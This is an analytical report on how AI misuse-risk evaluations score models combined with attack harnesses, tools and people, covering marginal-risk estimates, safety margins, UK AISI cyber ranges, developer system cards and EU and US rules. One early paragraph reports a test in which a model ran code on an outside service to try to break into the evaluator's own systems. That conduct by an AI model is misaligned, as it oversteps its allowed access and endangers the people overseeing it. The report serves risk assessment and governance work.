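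Time may be harder to find than money, because a developer that wants to release a model next week can't wait a month. METR's rule for unfinished tests still applies, so if the evaluators can't show that the model is below the threshold, the developer should act as if it is above.

The third objection is that a strong attack harness is dangerous. If evaluators publish it, they give attackers the part that was hardest to build, but if they keep it secret, outsiders can't check the result. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing the scores for all four conditions, the budgets, the number of runs and a general description of the tools, and by letting a trusted second evaluator run the harness privately. They can also publish results from a common harness that adds little to what attackers already have. These measures are weaker than full publication, because outsiders have to trust the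 second evaluator, but they would reveal most of the mistakes described here.

Even a private test can do harm if the model gets out of the test environment. In one UK AISI test, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but UK AISI says it could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure. Tests with stronger harnesses and more realistic tools need better containment.

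## From combined performance to a risk estimate

In the invented fuzzer example, the model and the fuzzer together succeeded in 65% of runs. To turn a score like that into an estimate of harm, evaluators also need to know how many people would use the combination, how often they would try, how they would fare against real targets and how much damage they would do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four quantities:

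expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They estimate the result once for attackers who make little or no use of AI and once for attackers who have it. The difference is the marginal risk, the extra harm that AI makes possible.

Because the four quantities are multiplied, modest changes in each can have a large combined effect. If a combination raised all four by half, the expected harm would be about five times as high. Errors also multiply, so if each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 16.

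### Who can use the combination

The number of attackers depends on how many people can get the tools and expertise the model needs. Almost anyone can get a free fuzzer, but it took security specialists to build Cato's attack harness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible users of an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users run published software without changing it. Skilled developers can adapt a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to an AI developer's.

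If a professional team strips out a model's safeguards or builds a harness, and then publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. An estimate that relies on how few people can build something is out of date as soon as one of those people shares it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, considers it an open question how to weigh help that makes many novices more effective against help that lets one attacker cause enormous harm. The two count equally in the expression above if they lead to the same expected harm. But a test that measures only whether a single attacker could cause a catastrophe would miss the harm from helping many novices.

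### Success outside the test

A test score carries over to a real attack only if the attacker gets the same chances to recover from failure. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that an attacker can restart from tasks where each attempt changes the target. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like. But a live login page may lock the account after a few failures, and the company may block the attacker's IP address.

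In the earlier example, 60 attempts turned a 5% success rate into a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker with a private copy can make all 60 attempts, but one whom the target shuts out after a single failure has only a 5% chance. Shutting attackers out protects any particular company much better than it protects companies in general. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try 60 equally vulnerable companies once each and again have a 95% chance of breaking into at least one.

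Real attempts also include steps that the test may have left out. In the laboratory trial with novices, models that did very well on written questions produced no clear increase in finished work.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same combination. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite work in which language models helped a popular fuzzing tool test more code. They expect defenders to benefit more than attackers from this kind of search, because defenders have better access to their own systems and can look for flaws before anyone attacks.

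But an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a correct repair and they install it. Models often write repairs that pass every automatic test but are still wrong, as the AI Cyber Challenge flaws showed. If models speed up finding flaws more than repairing them, attackers may benefit first.

The balance also varies between threats. Kapoor and colleagues found no comparable defence against people who use image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. The software runs on ordinary phones and laptops, and a better image model doesn't help the victims.

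### A worked estimate

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attack ten small companies a year. Without the model, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is 1,000 × 10 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $5 million a year.

A model in a particular harness lets each criminal who uses it make 20 attacks a year and raises each attack's chance of success to 3%. If the harness is free, 600 of the criminals use it. If running it takes a skilled team, only ten do. In both cases, the rest carry on as before.

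| | No model | Free harness | Expensive harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals using the combination | 0 | 600 | 10 |
| Harm they cause | $0 | $18 million | $0.3 million |
| Harm the others cause | $5 million | $2 million | $4.95 million |
| Total | $5 million | $20 million | $5.25 million |
| Marginal risk | | +$15 million | +$0.25 million |

The combined test score is the same in both cases because the model and the harness are the same, but the marginal risk is 60 times as high when the harness is free.

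Now suppose software makers also use the combination, and repair enough flaws to cut every attack's chance of success by a tenth. The total falls only to $18 million with the free harness, but it falls to about $4.7 million with the expensive one, which is less than the harm without the model.

That reassuring result could easily change. If one of the ten skilled teams published the harness, the marginal risk before any repairs could rise from $0.25 million to $15 million with no change to the model. The result also assumes that the ten teams attack the same small companies as everyone else. If they instead attacked hospitals and power companies, with each success causing $50 million in harm, the combination would raise the harm they cause from $50 million to $300 million a year.

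### What happened when researchers tried this

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the expression to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. They estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven cases and lowered it in two. Some of the increases came mainly from a larger number of attackers, and others mainly from attacks that succeeded more often or did more damage.

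These numbers are very uncertain, and the researchers advise against using them for decisions. Nine human experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. Language models simulating experts gave the estimates for the others. When both estimated the same case, the humans' estimates of the increase in harm were much larger, sometimes by more than ten times. The two decreases are also doubtful. The language models' estimates did account for AI tools misleading or hindering some attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline estimates, which pulled down the averages.

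The human experts disagreed less about the chance of success than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage they would do, partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Tests of a combination mostly provide evidence about the chance of success, so even a perfect test would leave much of the uncertainty. Evaluators would need crime data and intelligence about attackers to reduce the rest.

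*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations don't take the earlier step of systematically setting out how people might misuse their systems. It adds that methods for doing so are immature, particularly when a model's abilities depend on the tools connected to it.

### Compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people assessing an open model should judge its marginal risk rather than the total risk of the activity it might assist. If a model repeats information anyone can find on the internet, restricting it achieves little and burdens its legitimate users. Their framework has assessors describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences. Assessors then look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Six of seven earlier studies of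 misuse left at least one of these steps incomplete.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to automated searches for software flaws and concluded that open models added little risk, because attackers already had fuzzers and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model this way. That conclusion is now out of date because a mid-range open-weight model has found critical flaws in Chrome. But they stated their assumptions, including that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, so it is easy to see which parts of their assessment need revising.

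*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal risk, but recommends stating it as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with a world that already contains the most dangerous models available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which they mean. The difference between the two baselines grows with every release. Suppose the expected harm starts at $5 million and each new model adds 10% to the latest total. After ten releases it is about $13 million. A rule that allowed increases of up to 10% over existing models would permit all ten releases, while a rule that capped the total at 50% above the original $5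 million would block the fifth.

Companies have a reason to prefer the more permissive comparison. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety policies that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. But the company can't easily test the competitor's model, so it may misjudge it. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also increase with the number of users, whatever competitors do. One careless company could also lead many others to lower their standards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially critical of the "slippery slope" of comparing each open-weight release with the one before.

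The permissive comparison, which measures a new model against existing ones, gives the better estimate of what a single decision changes. If four similar models are already on thousands of computers, blocking a fifth prevents only the harm that the fifth would add. But a government or company that makes every decision this way never decides how much total risk to accept. It also needs a limit on total risk, measured from a fixed starting point, and a plan for reducing risk from existing models as the total approaches that limit.

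Neither comparison works if the assessor looks at each model only by itself. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that models judged safe individually can enable misuse when combined.

### Improvement after release

A risk estimate also ages, because people keep building better harnesses and tools for models that are already out. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much this matters. They compared each improvement with the extra computing power that a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same result. If an improved model trained with C units of computing does as well as an ordinary one trained with C′ units, then

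compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On some tests of facts and arithmetic it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5. Any extra training typically took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, though some methods multiplied the computing needed to run the model by a hundred.

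The estimates were rough. Davidson and colleagues took their data from papers by other researchers, who may have picked tests that suited their methods. The gain also becomes enormous on any test where extra training barely helps. One estimate was 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. The measure is least useful for harnesses, because a model without one can't run a program or browse the web, however much training it has had.

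Later measurements also found gains, but in different units. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the gain from training models to reason at length at about 10 on three science and mathematics tests. UK AISI's figure for good elicitation was 5 to 20. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker had only eight hours on one high-end chip, and no outside help, to improve an open-weight model's hacking. The model's success rate rose by more than 40% of its starting value. The test had only 36 puzzles, from a competition for high-school students, so the result shows that an improvement can take little computing but not how much it would help against a real company.

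The largest recent gain came from harnesses that other models wrote. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to build harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, using 195 sample questions about what characters in short stories believe and want. On the full set of 3,900 questions, the best harness raised the small model's average score from 49% to 91% without changing its weights. Much of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code. On one of the four benchmarks, for example, the best harnesses contained rules that gave the answers.

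Few dangerous tasks are likely to reduce to rules so neatly, but the experiment shows that a new model can make an old one more capable even if the old one's developer does nothing. A released model's combined score should therefore come with a date as well as a description of the harness.

If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can respond to a new harness by watching for misuse, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. It can't do this with open weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can ask websites to stop offering the files, but existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on. Defenders also keep their copies and can benefit from better harnesses.

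### Safety margins and retests

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety margin: adding protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Suppose that level is a combined score of 50% and the margin is 15 points, so the developer adds protections at 35%. A model that scores 33% is released without them. If a later harness adds 28 points, the difference Starace found between the best and worst harness for one model, the score rises to 61%.

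A 30-point margin would have flagged this model, but it would also restrict many models that never become dangerous and keep defenders from using them. No fixed margin suits every model, because a harness helps most when a model succeeds some of the time. Starace warns that the gap between harnesses may not shrink as models improve. A margin wide enough for one generation could therefore be too narrow for the next. Testing with the strongest realistic harness reduces the margin needed, because it leaves less improvement for others to find.

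Some developers already try to account for outside tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of testing models in a way that accounts for the tools and harnesses "in the current ecosystem". The policy also mentions that automated AI research could lead to further improvements, but the reviewers gave it only 25% on this point and asked how the developer takes those improvements into account.

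Tse and colleagues argue for a wider margin when a developer releases a model's weights. They say the developer should assume that attackers will remove the safeguards and retrain the model, and should test what the model can do after that. They would set the threshold by an overall judgement of the model, its likely users and society's defences, which leaves developers a lot of discretion. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models itself. It released GLM-5.3 first to approved security partners, then more widely through its own service, and only later as downloadable weights. Problems found in the earlier stages could still have stopped the release of the weights.

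Retesting replaces some of the guesswork with measurement. Tse and colleagues recommend it whenever a model's training, design, use of tools or form of release changes materially. A developer will know about its own changes, but might not hear about a harness that a criminal group builds in private. Regular retests would catch more of these improvements, provided the evaluators' own harnesses keep up with the attackers'. Retests can still come too late, since attackers can use a new harness while evaluators are preparing the test.

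The margin has to cover whatever improvement happens before someone can act on a new result:

margin needed = expected gain per year × years until the developer can next act

If harnesses add 10 points a year, a developer that retests a hosted model every six months needs a margin of about 5 points, plus an allowance for errors in the test. If the developer releases the weights, it can still use a retest to warn defenders and inform the next release, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If people will use the model for three years, the margin has to be about 30 points from the start. The expected gain is the weak part of this calculation, because the studies since 2023 measured different improvements on different tests and so don't provide a yearly rate. A single published harness could also add 30 points in a day.

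## What current reports and rules cover

A model can't attack a computer network without a harness, so the official hacking tests of 2026 already score the two together. To interpret one of these scores, a reader needs to know how the harness worked, whether the model had specialist tools, what those tools achieve without the model, how well people do on the same task, and whether the testers allowed for later improvement.

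### Government cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. The Last Ones, a UK AISI range, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release its weights, reached step 17 on average when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July, close to April's second-best result.

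Each attempt in April could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, and the announcement gives no success rate for people.

The results soon went out of date. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The earlier version had completed it in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts the increase could be luck. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

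UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route for the model to find. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

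| Model | Successful runs | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve straight successes are strong evidence, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. The figure for GPT-6 Astra counts only the runs that finished, which could make the model look more reliable than it was. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests.

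The failure of the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly makes up for a missing baseline. If it had the same harness and tools as the two newer models, those weren't enough for a fairly strong model to break into the network, so the newer models must have added something essential. According to UK AISI, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

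Shorter tests showed only a modest difference between these models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on individual network attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On finding and exploiting flaws, they averaged 85% and 100%. But on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished. Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack, and the model also has to work out the steps itself.

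Irregular and UK AISI reached different conclusions about well-protected targets. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" ones. UK AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that the model has reached the company's critical threshold, which covers attacks on hardened targets. The two evaluators may have used different harnesses or budgets, or may mean different things by "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum says there is limited agreement on what counts as best practice in security.

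A range is a simulation, but UK AISI has also had models look for weaknesses in a real computing system. It reports that one model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack. This comparison with human review is limited because it relies on the engineers' judgement, not on an actual review.

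### What developers report

Developers publish their test results in system cards, which also describe a model's safeguards. The critical rating in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies to the model combined with tools, because the card explains the rating by saying that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access."

InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in testing led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. How much the experts did matters because OpenAI's threshold requires the model to work without a person guiding each step. The testing would fit that requirement if the experts only chose the targets and set up the tools, but not if they also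 told the model which leads to follow.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to the technology company noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Testers can't use the original version to measure how much a better harness adds to this model, because the model already has the maximum score.

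Anthropic's cyber tests also give the model a harness. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes the model as working in an agentic harness with little human steering. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 names four cyber tests, including ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz. Google's service for running fuzzers on open-source software is also called OSS-Fuzz. Because fuzzers already work on such software, a fuzzer-only score would be a natural baseline for the OSS-Fuzz test.

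Anthropic's biology tests include people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.

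If the teams used all 16 hours and a working day is eight hours, the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. But nobody did the work without the model for comparison, and METR's first trial with software developers showed how wrong such estimates can be. The speed-up also matters less for risk because no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and producing an unworkable plan faster doesn't bring anyone much closer to carrying it out.

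The teams also had serious operational problems, some caused by the product and its tools rather than the model. A better harness might therefore have produced better reports. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but wants the company to say what result would have changed that decision.

OpenAI's newest biology tests mostly measure the model working by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't look up the answers. OpenAI uses it to explore whether a model could help researchers choose what to study, but no researcher works with the model during the test. Another evaluation measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow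 GPT-6.2 Astra can do on its own. Neither would detect the practical problems that novices had in the laboratory trial.

Some outside evaluators test a model with different sets of safeguards, which are part of the system people use. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one model in several configurations. The versions with all their safeguards refused every request for help with evading screening. An early version tested without the separate filters that OpenAI places around the model rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. Testing only the complete product would have missed the early version's weakness, because the filters compensated for it.

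SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later, which is enough time for automated tests but not for a trial with people.

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 most clearly shows the difference between a quick test of a model and a study of the model combined with tools and people. METR (2026) first examined the model through ordinary programming access, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. On how far AI is automating research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a later assessment that used much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, that assessment estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research and development about 1.9-fold, and possibly up to threefold. The estimate covers models, staff and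 internal tools together, so no test of the model alone could have produced it.

### The five questions

The table compares five of these evaluations. "Unclear" doesn't mean no, because a full technical report may give details that a summary leaves out.

| Evaluation | Harness described? | Specialist tools? | Tool-only baseline? | Human comparison? | Later improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
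| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Assumed in the rating | Unclear | Unclear | Partly: card updated for a new product |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 (biology exercise) | Unclear | Some tools, type unclear | Unclear | Estimated: 15 working days | Unclear |
| UK AISI, Mythos Preview announcement | No | Not mentioned | No | Estimated: 20 hours | Partly: expects gains from more tokens |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Estimated: 20 hours | Unclear |
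| UK AISI, Zero Energy | Unclear | Known tools, plus some the models built | Partly: an older model failed | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the five clearly has a tool-only baseline. This matters less for a whole network attack, where GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that tools alone wouldn't get far. It matters much more for claims about finding flaws, since plain fuzzing found more than half of the flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge.

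The human comparisons are estimates of time, which help show how much work a model might save. They don't show how often a person would succeed, or how much better a person would do with the model.

Developers can deal with later improvement by updating a model's card. Almost four weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

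### What the developers' thresholds require

A developer's risk framework sets the capability thresholds that its tests are supposed to check. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members' cyber thresholds shows that several already refer to a model combined with tools or people. OpenAI's critical threshold covers a "tool-augmented model". Amazon's covers help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so checking it properly requires a baseline without the model. Google's first cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm", which is a form of marginal risk.

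OpenAI's wording isn't always consistent. In a later explanation of the same critical threshold, it refers only to "a model" that can find and exploit flaws without human intervention. A literal reader might think a test without tools is enough, but OpenAI makes clear in the GPT-6 Astra card that it counts tools.

Most of the thresholds cover either a model helping novices or a model attacking on its own. The Frontier Model Forum says that frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded attackers might use models, even though such attackers could do the most damage. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its critical threshold includes a model helping a well-resourced expert attack hardened targets. Frameworks that leave out such attackers may miss some of the most dangerous combinations of models and people.

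The companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law doesn't specify which harness, tools or baseline they must use in their tests, so a developer can run weak tests and still comply if its framework permits them.

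### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, which is binding, distinguishes models from systems. Its preamble says that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need other components, such as a user interface, to become systems. A company that puts its own harness around somebody else's model is therefore usually the provider of the system, not the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows why this difference matters for risk. Both products use the same model, but Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations Anthropic has approved.

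The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to providers of models that could pose a systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The tools a model can use are one of the factors the European Commission may consider when deciding whether to put it in this group. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

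The distinction between models and systems can leave a gap. If a small company builds a powerful harness for a mid-range model, the model's provider may have no duty to assess systemic risk, because the model alone isn't capable enough to trigger one. The small company provides only a system, so its duties depend mainly on the system's intended use. Perhaps no one, then, has to test the combination for the harms that worry evaluators most.

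The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter comes close to requiring a score for the model combined with tools and people. Signatories must guard against "under-elicitation", or testing that fails to bring out a model's full abilities, by adjusting, for example, computing power, harness and tools. Their effort must at least match what the "misuse actors" in the relevant threat model could realistically make. Testing must also match the "expected use context", including the harnesses and tools that the provider plans for the model. This context also includes those that people already use with similar models, if the provider knows of them and can't rule out the same use.

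The first requirement covers attackers and the second covers ordinary users, so a provider can't comply just by testing the product it sells. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do and for improvement after the test. Providers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if new tools materially change what a model can do.

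The Code doesn't explicitly require a tool-only baseline. It lists human uplift trials as one of several methods a provider may choose, so a provider could follow the Code without finding out what its model adds to a fuzzer or an expert. Providers send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how closely a provider's tests matched real attackers.

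Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they must show in some other adequate way that they meet their duties.

### American guidance

NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, issues voluntary guidance. Its January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft encourages evaluators to state their settings, which can make scores for a model combined with tools easier to interpret. But because it concerns automated benchmarks, it doesn't give a method for measuring how much a model helps a person.

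US agencies also had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). Because the process is classified, outsiders won't be able to check whether the models were tested with strong enough tools.

### How far is the criticism fair?

Official evaluations of hacking no longer report only standalone scores. UK AISI uses its cyber ranges to test models that can use tools over many hours, OpenAI assumes tools in its critical rating, and under the EU Code, signatories should match the harnesses that attackers could use. The criticism that evaluations report only standalone scores is more accurate for some biology tests, including Bio-Probe, and for Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, which deliberately excludes the harness.

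A more accurate criticism is that evaluators test one combination without finding out what each part contributes. They can fairly reply that the tests are already hard to keep up to date. UK AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute tested them. Constantin also quotes a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who said the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Evaluators who spend months building a range may not have time to run every model in several harnesses before release.

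A tool-only baseline is easier to add, though. Evaluators could run a fuzzer or an automated attack tool on a range once, before testing any models, and reuse the result for every later model until the tools improve. This would add little time to the five months UK AISI spent building Zero Energy.

Newer models may need less help, but testing them alone can still miss what tools and people add. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 finished it with a minimal harness that only showed it the screen. The models that built their own tools in Zero Energy are better evidence that newer models need less help, because their task was hacking. But a better harness still helped GPT-5.5 on very difficult tasks, and a model that can write a tool may still save time by starting with a good one. A person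 might also add to what the model can do.

The missing measurements matter more when a model doesn't succeed in every run. GPT-6.2 Astra did, so a stronger harness couldn't have changed the conclusion that it needs strong safeguards. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only once, and its developer planned to let anyone download the model. Testing a model like this with several strong harnesses would be far more useful than repeating the same test on a model that has already passed.
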